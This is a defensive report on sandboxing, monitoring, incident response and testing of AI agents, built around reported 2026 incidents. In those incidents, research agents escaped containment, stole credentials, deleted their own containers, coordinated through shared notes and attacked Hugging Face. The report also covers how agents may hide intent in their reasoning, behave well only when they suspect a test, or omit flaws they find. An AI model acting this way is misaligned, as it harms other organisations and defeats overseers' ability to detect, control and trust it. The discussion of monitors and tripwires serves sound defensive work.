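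Anthropic does not use the same sandbox everywhere. According to Willison, code in its Claude chat service runs under gVisor, Claude Code uses the operating system's own sandbox on an engineer's computer, and Cowork, an agent for office work, gets a full VM. An organisation could make a similar division:

| Risk | Example | Isolation | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent corrects public documentation while its user watches | Container or operating-system sandbox, with no passwords or private folders | Only approved addresses |
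| Medium | The invoicing agent | New microVM for each job, with credentials kept outside | No direct internet access; separate firewall outside the host |
| High | An unreleased model takes a hacking test without safeguards | Dedicated computers that hold nothing else of value, with a new VM for each run | No internet access, even through other services; two separate network layers |

A job should move up a level if it involves secrets as well as text from strangers, if the company plans thousands of runs, or if someone has weakened the model's safeguards. A job can move down if the company removes whatever made it dangerous. For example, giving the invoicing agent fake customer records instead of real ones may reduce the risk more than a stronger sandbox would.

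The invoicing agent still needs software packages. The company can give it a mirror that contains only approved packages, accepts no files from agents and cannot fetch anything itself. A separate process, which the agent cannot contact, adds new packages each night. When the agent needs a package that is missing, it should have an easy way to report this and stop.

### The case for and against full disconnection

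For high-risk work, an organisation could disconnect the computers from every outside network (an air gap). In the cases from the summer of 2026, agents reached their victims over the internet, so an air gap would have prevented the harm to other organisations. An air gap is also simpler to check than a firewall, because someone can trace the cables and remove the wireless hardware without relying on a policy file being correct. Hacking tests suit an air gap because the testers usually know in advance which programs and files the agent will need.

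An air gap does not guarantee security. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that attackers can sometimes get into air-gapped systems through ingenuity or with a bit of help. Somebody has to carry files in and out, and may carry something harmful along with them. Software updates arrive late, so known flaws stay open for longer. Agents inside the gap can still attack anything else there. Disconnecting OpenAI's whole research cluster as one unit would have protected Hugging Face, but agents could still have read secrets stored in the cluster.

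Disconnection also rules out a lot of useful work. The invoicing agent runs on a rented model, so it cannot do anything without a connection to the supplier. The company could run an open-weight model on its own hardware, but it would have to maintain that hardware and might get worse results. AISI had given its agents internet access so that its tests would resemble a real attack, and it would learn less about such attacks from a disconnected test. Anthropic argues more broadly that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, more is lost by not using them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but any company thinking of disconnecting an agent still has to consider the work it would lose.

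An air gap is therefore justified for tests of highly capable models without safeguards, as long as the tasks do not need live websites. It makes little sense for everyday coding. To get results out of a disconnected test, the testers can limit what they export to a score and a short record in a fixed format, and read the full transcripts on a computer inside the isolated network.

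## Detecting misbehaviour and stopping it

An agent may escape its sandbox, or do harm inside it using permissions it needs for its job. Somebody then has to notice and act before the harm spreads. Large organisations usually have a security operations centre, whose analysts watch for alerts and follow a set routine when one turns out to be serious. Most of that routine works for agents too, but it is usually designed for an intruder who works at human speed and leaves evidence a person can read.

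### Records that the agent cannot change

Security teams normally copy logs to a separate system as events happen, so that an intruder who takes over a server cannot erase the evidence. For the invoicing agent, the company needs logs from several places. The harness can record each tool request and its result. The operating system can record what the agent's programs do, much of which never passes through the harness. The package mirror and the code repository can each record the requests they receive. If every entry identifies the run and the model version, an investigator can later combine the logs to reconstruct what happened. The sandbox should be able to add entries to the log store but not change or delete them.

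Agents try to alter their records, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. On 19 July, containers and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's research cluster disappeared 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, so the agents had probably deleted them. By then the agents had also read credentials for the monitoring tool. Passwords that give control of logging therefore have to stay out of any system an agent might take over.

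Transcripts take up a lot of space and often contain customers' data, so companies have reasons to delete them early. But Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, by which time a company that deletes transcripts after 90 days would have lost the evidence.

### Signals from infrastructure

Monitoring usually starts with logins, network connections, new processes and other activity on the company's machines. This kind of monitoring raised the June alert about a port sweep at OpenAI and the 19 July alert that led to the discovery of the agents' activity.

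Elastic, a security software company, compared its detection rules with the Hugging Face intrusion and recommends watching for four things:

- a process that handles outside data starts a command shell or a downloader
- something collects credentials from files or settings
- somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a new program, or one connected to an AI agent, contacts an unusual destination

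Elastic advises keeping these four rules active even for approved agents, but relaxing the rules about routine steps, such as repeated package installations. A company following this advice would not exempt its coding agent from all such rules, even though the agent runs shell commands and installs packages all day. For the invoicing agent, the first of the four will produce many false alarms and the other three will be more useful.

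Some common warning signs worked badly in July. Many companies block or flag traffic to websites with a bad reputation, but the agents at Hugging Face passed commands through public datasets and text-sharing sites. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that those sites have excellent reputations. Many of the agents' early probes were also too minor to escalate individually, according to a SANS article by Rob T. Lee. A rule that adds up the minor alerts from each run would work better than one that judges each alert separately.

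The origin of a request was a more promising signal. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes how the agents took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face machine and used them from two outside hosting companies. The credentials were valid, so only the origin of the requests was suspicious. Hugging Face has since committed to flagging tokens that appear in unexpected places. The invoicing company can do the same by raising an alarm whenever the agent's token arrives from outside the agent's container.

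Unusually high spending can also be a sign of misbehaviour. Shostack mentions a claim that the model at OpenAI went $100,000 over its budget, but adds that the figure may instead be the cost of the response. The invoicing company should investigate any run that costs ten times the usual amount, even if every action in it seems normal.

### Tripwires

A **tripwire** is a decoy file, credential or service that raises an alarm when something accesses it. The company could leave a fake payroll password in the agent's working folder. No job requires it, so almost any attempt to use it deserves attention.

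Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the security industry's main review of the July intrusion, recommends using many more decoys. Gadi Evron, the chief executive of the security company Knostic, led the review, and more than 50 security leaders contributed, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release. Lee, a co-author, explains that agents cannot easily tell real credentials and systems from decoys, so fake accounts, package registries and whole clusters can slow an agent down and give defenders a reliable alarm. Lee admits to being an interested party and gives no measurements, but OpenAI has also decided to add tripwires to its research environment.

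The SANS Institute panel expected tripwires to stay useful longer than rules that detect known attacks. An agent has to try a stolen password to benefit from it, however it got the password.

A tripwire cannot detect harm that an agent does with its ordinary access. The invoicing agent could introduce a subtle error into the tax code without touching the payroll password. Agents that share notes could also warn each other about a decoy, so the company should change its decoys regularly. Backup programs and the company's own security scanners will set off some tripwires by accident, and staff need to exclude those programs so that false alarms don't lead them to ignore real ones.

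### Using AI to read an agent's actions and reasoning

A second model can read an agent's actions, and the reasoning it writes down before acting, and flag anything concerning. OpenAI had used such monitors for some time, mainly on coding agents inside the company. It had given less attention to research workloads, where the July incident began. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Its monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security measures.

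Reviewing agents' written reasoning can reveal an attack before it happens. A network log shows a connection to Hugging Face, where a research agent might normally download something, but the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to attack it.

That advantage lasts only while models write readable reasoning that reflects what they are doing. A model might leave out its real reason, or use wording whose full meaning the reviewer would miss. If a developer penalises a model during training for admitting in its reasoning that it is cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without admitting it. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore need to be careful about scoring it. The reviewer should also check every explanation against the recorded actions, because the agent under suspicion wrote it and the reviewer could be persuaded by it.

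Evron wants defenders to watch agents' actions and decisions from within, "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing", according to Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*. External monitoring is less dispensable than that suggests, since it raised the alarm at OpenAI and at AISI. It also covers programs that the agent has started and no longer controls through its harness. The company needs both, because they fail in different ways:

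| Source of alarms | What it could catch in the invoicing job | What it would probably miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The agent's token appears at an unknown address | Harm through permitted actions | Many, because coding agents often do unusual things |
| Tripwires | The agent tries the fake payroll password | Anything that does not touch a decoy | Few |
| AI review | The agent writes that it will weaken a test to make it pass | Plans that the agent does not write down | Depends on the monitor and the task |

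### Ten dangerous runs in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 correct ones.

- The monitor catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 dangerous runs on an average day.
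- It also flags 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000 harmless runs.
- Fewer than one alarm in 100 is therefore real.

If a person needs 30 minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 505 hours. The developer would need 21 people on duty at all times, and each would see a real case about once in every 48 hours of checking. People who do this work tend to start assuming that the next alarm is false too.

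A second monitor that examines only the flagged runs can reduce the load. Suppose it works differently from the first, and passes on 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The table compares it with a second monitor that closely resembles the first and so tends to make the same mistakes. That one passes on 98 percent of the dangerous runs and 60 percent of the harmless ones. All these rates are invented.

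| | First monitor alone | With a different second filter | With a similar second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms per day | 9.5 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| False alarms per day | 1,000 | 50 | 600 |
| Hours of review per day | 505 | 29 | 305 |
| Dangerous runs missed per year | 183 | 529 | 252 |

The second filter saves 94 percent of the work, but with it the developer misses nearly three times as many dangerous runs. A sensible compromise is to have people check a random sample of the alarms this filter dismisses, so that they can find out what it is missing and adjust it.

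Both filters may also miss harm that shows up only across several runs. The note an agent left on OpenAI's package mirror, asking other agents for a missing file, would look harmless to a reviewer who saw a single transcript. It became worrying only once other agents began to answer. Monitors therefore need to compare runs that touch the same files, credentials or services.

Links between runs can also help defenders. If the ten dangerous runs belong to one group, as hundreds did in July, catching one may be enough to find the rest. The chance of missing all ten would be tiny if the monitor's errors were independent. But if all ten agents use the same method, which the monitor either recognises or doesn't, that chance is 5 percent with the first monitor alone and 14.5 percent when the different second filter is added.

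The developer could also check each alarm faster. Elastic advertises that AI agents cut its own security team's time per alert from 30 minutes to under three. At three minutes each, the developer's 1,000 alarms would take about 50 hours. But much of the saving presumably comes from letting a model do part of the judging, so the agents act as a second filter that can make the same kinds of mistake as the first.

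The developer could instead pause every flagged run automatically and check it later. This would stop about 1,000 harmless runs a day, only 0.1 percent of the work. For a cheap job that is easy to restart, pausing is much better than letting the agent continue while a person decides.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the task. OpenAI says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the hacking in ExploitGym as unsafe, as expected when hacking was the task. A filter that flags every run of a hacking test cannot help responders tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. OpenAI also says another safeguard, a model that reviews actions needing extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts it tested. It gives no false-alarm rate for that test, so it is hard to know whether staff could have kept up with the alerts.

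### An alarm that reached nobody in time

Hugging Face had a language model do the first round of triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency. The model connected signals from different parts of the system that together indicated an attack. But the software failed to rate the combined alert as critical, so it did not call the staff on duty. In a passage that Delinea quotes, Hugging Face acknowledges that it lost "precious time" as a result. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, when fewer people were likely to notice the alert without being called. A serious alert at Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

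The amount of activity made the attack harder to assess. Most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Delinea counts only 271 from the phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. An analyst who read 100 actions at random would have had about a one in five chance of seeing none of those 271.

Access controls limited the damage in the meantime, for example by refusing 84 operations on Hugging Face's stored credentials and keys. Delinea concludes that defenders should depend less on anyone noticing an attack in time. Delinea sells access controls, but its figures support the argument. Refusals like these are also good triggers for alarms, because a service that is working properly rarely makes so many requests for keys it isn't allowed to have.

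### Deciding within half an hour

In most incidents, a company expects fairly strong evidence before anyone shuts down a system that the business needs. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using the package mirror as a route into the network, and still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof:

1. When a monitor flags something of concern, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
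2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. That person may end the experiment.
3. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page. It is also building tools to stop all runs of a particular type of workload, agent or test at once.

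On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Even if OpenAI had taken the full 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to decide, the pause would have come at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. An hour is still too slow for some attacks. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential gave the agents full control of two clusters within a second, so only a barrier already in place could have stopped that step.

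OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, and over nine days before the alert that started its investigation. But OpenAI improved these monitors after studying what the agents had done, so the monitors ought to recognise that behaviour. The estimate also covers only the alert. Responders would still have had to take the page seriously among any false alarms that day, and in June they had a correct alert and let the run go on. A fairer test would run the monitors on incidents that their designers have not seen and also count the false alarms.

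Outside practitioners have judged OpenAI's earlier decisions harshly. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security instructor Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not ensure it would detect further attacks on the mirror. Williams had the benefit of hindsight, but the criticism depends little on it, because responders already knew by 5 July that someone had taken administrator control of the mirror. They replaced it within about a day.

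### Who may stop valuable work

A rule that tells people to pause an agent is of little use if they are afraid to follow it. Training runs can be expensive, and the researchers who depend on them may outrank the on-call engineer who has to decide whether to pause one. If the engineer pauses a run over a false alarm, everyone will know who caused the delay, but probably nobody will ask about a decision to let the run continue if nothing goes wrong.

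The industry post-mortem recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that somebody be given authority in advance to shut it down. OpenAI is also writing down who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart. Above all, such a policy should make stopping easier than restarting. At the invoicing company, any engineer on duty should be able to pause the agent without asking. Restarting it should need the agreement of someone who has read the evidence and whose own deadline does not depend on the agent. Managers should also thank people for reasonable pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, because otherwise people will soon pause the agent less often.

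False alarms make this policy harder to follow too. If OpenAI's monitors paged staff many times a night, 30 minutes might not be enough to clear each alert conclusively. The teams would then either pause a lot of useful work or lower their standard for clearing an alert. Shostack, commenting on reports that OpenAI's staff struggle to keep up with the data from its evaluations, writes that "Volume overwhelms everything, especially judgment." A developer can reduce the volume by running fewer experiments at once, but that also slows its work.

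Some work is dangerous to interrupt. If the engineer stops the invoicing agent halfway through converting a database, customers' records could end up in two incompatible formats. The company should design such jobs so that they can stop at any point and go back to the last complete state. It also needs another way to send invoices while the agent is off, particularly at the end of the month. An engineer who knows there is a backup will be quicker to stop the agent.

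### Stopping every copy

With a human intruder, responders usually disable the stolen account and disconnect the machine. Stopping an agent's model ends its reasoning, but the programs, accounts and scheduled jobs the agent created can remain active.

During OpenAI's clean-up, in the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. One of those accounts, created the previous afternoon, remained in place for more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs.

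Other copies of the model may be running. By 23 July, staff at OpenAI had reported that every job using the model family involved was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. A company can stop every copy only if it keeps a list of where each model runs. Stopping all jobs of one type depends on the same list, with each job labelled correctly. If one team has labelled its hacking test as general research, a command to stop all hacking tests will leave it running.

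For the invoicing agent, the engineer should revoke the token and cut the network connection, then freeze the container. Freezing it preserves the contents of its memory, which may include commands or stolen passwords that the agent never wrote to a file. Deleting the container would stop the agent just as well but would destroy that evidence.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Investigators normally copy disks, memory and logs before anyone repairs the system. When investigating an agent, they also need the transcript, the standing instructions and the exact version of the model in case they need to rerun it.

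Hugging Face had none of this at first, because the agents were running on another company's computers. But the agents had taken over an outside machine and used it as a base for the whole attack, and responders recovered some of the agents' logs from it while ending the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account, in which investigators matched the logged actions with commands and with the company's own records. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups, covering 9 to 13 July.

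Reading all this by hand would have been impractical, so Hugging Face gave it to AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of days. The SANS Institute estimates that it took about a day of work instead of three or four.

The attackers had split, compressed and encrypted much of their data, so the first automated scan found only about a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The investigators found the rest after working out the encryption and reversing it. A company that relied on the first scan would have failed to replace about three quarters of the stolen secrets.

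Agents also leave confusing evidence unintentionally. Lee describes records full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Elastic lists other oddities that can help investigators recognise an agent, such as repeating an action that has already worked, or following a skilled attack with a meaningless command. An AI system that reads such evidence may mistake part of it for fact. Investigators should therefore trace every important conclusion to a record that the attacker could not have written. No independent investigator has confirmed Hugging Face's reconstruction, according to noze.

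### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze, which cites Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

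Practitioners disagree about whether Hugging Face could have avoided the refusals. The technology services company WWT says in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax the filters for verified defenders, and that some applicants get approval within a business day. It advises every company that defends software to enrol before an incident. But Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way round the filters.

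WWT's account is more convincing on whether the programmes exist, because it names them and describes what they allow. But the programmes might not have solved Hugging Face's problem. According to WWT, the providers still block some categories for everyone, including command and control (the channels attackers use to direct machines they have taken over). Hugging Face's logs were full of material from such channels, and a filter that blocks people from building them could easily block someone trying to understand one.

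Shostack asks why the responders submitted the data when they could have asked a model to write tools for analysing it. Such tools could have sorted the logs and counted the events without the model ever seeing an attack command. The tools would have helped less with the encrypted data, because somebody had to study real examples to work out how the attackers had hidden it.

Attacks are hard to filter out because attack and defence can involve the same commands. CTech points out that the difference often lies in who gives a command, which system they control and what authority they have. A filter that works only on the text cannot detect these differences, so checking who the user is looks more promising than writing a better filter.

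The episode also became an argument about policy. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, says there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, argues that defenders need them because they can use them "without asking anyone's permission". In its own disclosure, Hugging Face is more careful and states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A model that helps a defender understand an attack could also help an attacker improve it.

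It is unclear how much the refusals slowed the response. The research group Cisco Talos says that changing models caused a delay but gives no figure, and Hugging Face still finished the analysis much sooner than it could have by hand.

The practical advice is less controversial. Lee recommends a tested model as the fallback, rather than an exception process. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, the forensics instructor DeGrazia recommends keeping both commercial and local models available, since commercial ones are usually better and local ones keep data private. A local model is useful even to a company with verified access because, according to WWT, some attackers now put text in their malware to provoke a refusal. The invoicing company probably can't afford the hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.2, but it could test a smaller one on old logs or hire an incident response firm that already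 has a local model.

### Replacing credentials and rebuilding

Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters that the agents had never entered. Replacing only the credentials known to be stolen, as companies do after a small break-in, would not have been enough, because the agents had read 136 keys in a single operation and Hugging Face could not show where all of them had gone. The agents had also taken a signing key, which Hugging Face used to create valid access tokens. They could have used it to make new tokens after the stolen ones were cancelled, so the company had to replace the signing key itself.

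Responders should replace credentials after they have cut off the agent, or it may read the new ones. Delinea considers this replacement the largest cost of the incident. Credentials that expire within minutes would have left far less to replace. The invoicing agent's token already expires after each job, but the company should also replace any password the agent could read in the configuration files.

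Hugging Face then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Lee. Its responders could not reliably tell leftover test code from real rootkits, so rebuilding was safer than trying to prove that each machine was clean. The post-mortem recommends rebuilding as a general response to attacks by agents. Hugging Face also compared its published software with records of what it should contain and found no changes.

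Restoring a system from a backup or rebuilding it may not remove the problem if the backup was made after the misbehaviour began or the new system has a flaw of its own. If the agent had been misbehaving for weeks before anyone noticed, last Friday's backup may contain its work. OpenAI's replacement mirror, for example, was new but had another flaw. The invoicing company should also review the code changes it accepted from the agent before the incident, since a rebuild would reinstall them.

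### Telling the people affected

Companies that suffer a break-in usually have to tell customers, regulators and sometimes the police. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the journalist Booth (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police about its break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens while it was still assessing whether the agents had reached any customer data.

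A company that runs agents also has to ask whether an attack came from them. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and three days later it had to write as the likely source of the attack. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face recognised the address of OpenAI's mirror and an outside account that the agents had used. An organisation that finds its agent has been active in another organisation's systems should send the same kinds of detail, with exact times, so that the other organisation can search its logs.

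The company should notify the victim before it is certain, because the victim may have noticed nothing, as was the case with two of the organisations that Claude broke into. Legal advisers may prefer to wait, and the post-mortem lists liability and disclosure deadlines among the open questions. The company can reduce the delay by agreeing with its lawyers in advance on a short first message that gives the facts a victim needs and does not address fault.

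## Testing defences against an agent more skilled than the testers

The invoicing company now has narrow permissions, a microVM, a package mirror that cannot fetch anything, and a plan for stopping the agent. It has no evidence yet that any of this works. Companies usually get such evidence by paying people to attack their systems, but this agent may be better at attacking than anyone the company can hire.

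### What a penetration test establishes

In a **penetration test**, security specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission and report how they got in. Both sides agree beforehand which systems the testers may attack, by what methods and for how long. A test can prove that a flaw exists but can't prove that there are none, because the testers are limited by their own skill, the agreed methods and the time allowed.

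The tests are still worth paying for, because agent systems have many ordinary flaws. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that large commercial systems with strict development standards still had vulnerabilities, many of kinds long familiar from older software. The company should ask its testers to start inside the sandbox with the agent's token, since it needs to know about ways out as well as ways in.

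A failed attack by human testers is much weaker evidence of what the agent could do than a successful one. Two testers work about 160 hours in two weeks, while a thousand copies of an agent can work the same total in about ten minutes. Repeated attempts can succeed even when each one is unlikely to work. Attacks on the most resistant model in the prompt injection competition succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would more likely than not all fail, but 1,000 would almost certainly include a success.

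Skill can also change the result completely. AISI's Zero Energy network held against GPT-5.6 Sol but not against GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A testing sequence for the invoicing agent

The company can start with the properties that must hold whatever the agent does, and test those continually:

1. Staff write the security invariants, in words precise enough that a program could check them.
2. A program checks each invariant before every job. If any check fails, the job does not start.
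3. The same checks run again after every change to the model, harness, tools, permissions or network.
4. AI testers attack a copy of the environment, looking for ways to break the invariants that nobody has thought of.
5. Engineers repair what the testers find, add a check for it, and return to the second step.

CoSAI recommends the automatic checks in the phrase "Security controls need unit tests", referring to the small automatic tests that programmers write for their code. Two of the company's invariants could look like this:

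| Invariant | What the checking program does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the sandbox nor the package mirror can reach the internet | From each of them, tries every kind of connection, including name lookups, to a test server that the company runs outside its network | Nothing reaches the test server within ten minutes | Anything reaches it |
| The agent's token can propose changes to the invoicing code, but cannot approve them or open other repositories | With a newly issued token, proposes a harmless change, tries to approve it, and tries to read the payroll repository | The server accepts the proposal and refuses the other two requests | Any other result |

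The first check would also pass if the test server were switched off, so the program must also make the same connections from an ordinary office computer and confirm that they arrive. In the second check, the accepted proposal serves this purpose by showing that the token works. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), about a project in which AI agents wrote verified software, gives a real example of an empty check, a comparison that always succeeded because wrong file names had left it with no files to compare.

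Simple checks like these would have caught several of the summer's failures. Irregular's test environments let models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI onto the internet, though the models had been told they had no access. Some models found a gap in a hardened sandbox, which CoSAI traces to an error that the Linux documentation had warned about for a decade. A list of known mistakes is therefore a good source of checks.

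The first invariant includes the mirror because agents may take it over. After OpenAI's July repairs, the defences would have passed a retest that repeated the old attack, even though the new mirror had another flaw. A test that started on the mirror would have shown that the network still let the mirror's traffic out. Engineers should therefore retest the invariant as well as the flaw they repaired.

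A check run before a job starts cannot detect changes that happen during it. OpenAI is adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its controls still work. The invoicing company can rerun its checks every hour during long jobs, from a machine that the agent cannot reach.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Invariant checks test the barriers, but to find out how often the agent misbehaves, the company has to run it many times and count the failures. If the agent breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures are seen, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is close to 3/*n*.

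| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 100,000 real runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But to lower the bound to one expected failure across all its planned runs, the company needs about three times as many trials as runs, all without a failure. At $2 per trial, that would cost $600,000 for 100,000 runs. If a single failure turned up in 3,000 trials, the bound would rise to about 0.16 percent. If the company then fixed the cause, it could not keep the other 2,999 trials as evidence, because it ran them on the system before the fix.

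Clean runs are also weaker evidence about the barriers than their number suggests, because the agent may rarely have tried to escape. Suppose it tried to get out of the sandbox in only 30 of the 3,000 trials and failed each time. Those 30 failures give an upper bound of about 9.5 percent on the sandbox's failure rate per attempt. If a later model tries ten times as often, the bound of 0.1 percent per run no longer applies. Staff should therefore record blocked attempts separately.

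The calculation is wrong if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90 percent of trials. Only about 300 of the 3,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves at work, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent, or up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 real runs. If it recognises every trial, the trials provide no bound. Nobody can reliably measure how often the agent suspects a test, because it doesn't have to write down its suspicions. The company can make tests harder to recognise by starting trials from saved copies of real jobs, with fake customer data.

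A bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. OpenAI's models behaved very differently with the Codex harness and instructions, so results from one setup can be badly wrong for another. The bound also doesn't cover routes added after the trials. If the company later connects the agent to its bug tracker, none of the 3,000 runs could have included misuse of it.

### What AI testers have found

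AI testers can be as persistent as the agent. In August OpenAI announced tools that use its own models to test its research environments, and said it was moving towards continuous test attacks by AI agents.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the first large results. OpenAI had built offline environments for training and evaluation, and used its strongest models, with a lot of computing power, to attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Agents had crossed the same three kinds of boundary in July. The findings are good evidence that AI testers are useful, and that careful engineers still left openings even though they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

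Other AI testers attack the model instead of its surroundings. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, OpenAI built an AI attacker called GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, and judged it too effective to release. Such testing does little about an agent that misbehaves without being prompted by hostile text, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July.

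AI testers have produced the clearest numbers where another program can confirm each result. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project that compared a mathematical model of a computer with three reference implementations, two hardware designs and a simulator. The project's 77 automated test cases exposed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one was serious. The model assumed that a disk carries out requests in order, and the simulated disk did not.

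### Whether to believe the tester

An AI tester as capable as the agent is just as hard to trust, and may even be the same model. The break-ins of 2026 happened during hacking tests, and an AI red team runs the same kind of test, so it needs containment too. It should attack a separate copy of the system that holds fake data and no working credentials, and that connects only to the model's supplier.

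The agent under test could also attack the tester. An AI tester has to read whatever its target produces, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection like any other agent. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli tried to hack ten popular AI systems for penetration testing from the position of a malicious target, and found design flaws that several of the systems shared.

If the tester reports an escape, staff can check it without relying on the tester's account. For example, they can put a random string on a machine outside the sandbox and ask the tester for it. A report that the tester found nothing deserves less trust because staff cannot check it this way, and the tester may have missed a flaw, given up early or left something out.

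The omission need not be deliberate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents sometimes knew of a serious problem and did not mention it until someone asked. One theorem about crash recovery was worthless because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

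Staff can measure part of a tester's ability by planting flaws. If they hide 20 in the copy and the tester reports 12, they should assume that it misses many real ones too. Programmers do something similar in mutation testing, where they introduce errors on purpose to see whether their checks catch them. In the project that *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes, the agents' own tests passed but failed to detect three deliberately faulty versions of a program. Independent review, mutation testing and comparison with other programs caught the errors that the paper lists, all of which had passed the agents' checks. The paper concludes that when agents do the work, "only checks they cannot influence are evidence".

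Planted flaws would not expose an AI tester that reports them but withholds a real flaw. Using AI testers from different developers reduces this risk, because they would all have to withhold the same flaw to keep it hidden. Human testers, even if less skilled, can still help by examining the places where the AI testers disagree.

### Proving that a barrier holds

**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. As long as the assumptions behind the proof are true, no attacker, however skilled or persistent, can make the program violate a proved property.

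The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control of the hardware, and runs everything else, such as drivers and file systems, as ordinary programs. seL4 has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes three linked sets of proofs:

- The kernel's C code does what the specification requires.
- A system that follows the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability.
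- The compiled program behaves like the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The company could run the agent's Linux system in a virtual machine on top of seL4. If the agent took over Linux and then the software that manages its virtual machine, it would still have to get past the seL4 kernel. Heiser explains that each virtual machine has its own manager, which cannot break the isolation between machines.

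The proofs depend on conditions that a buyer could easily overlook. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work as the formal model predicts, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program's running time reveals information to another. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, so they do not cover seL4 on an ordinary multi-core server if it uses every core. Some properties also hold only on certain platforms, according to seL4's documentation.

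The proofs also do not cover the company's policy. If an administrator connects the agent's virtual machine to the payroll database, seL4 will enforce that arrangement.

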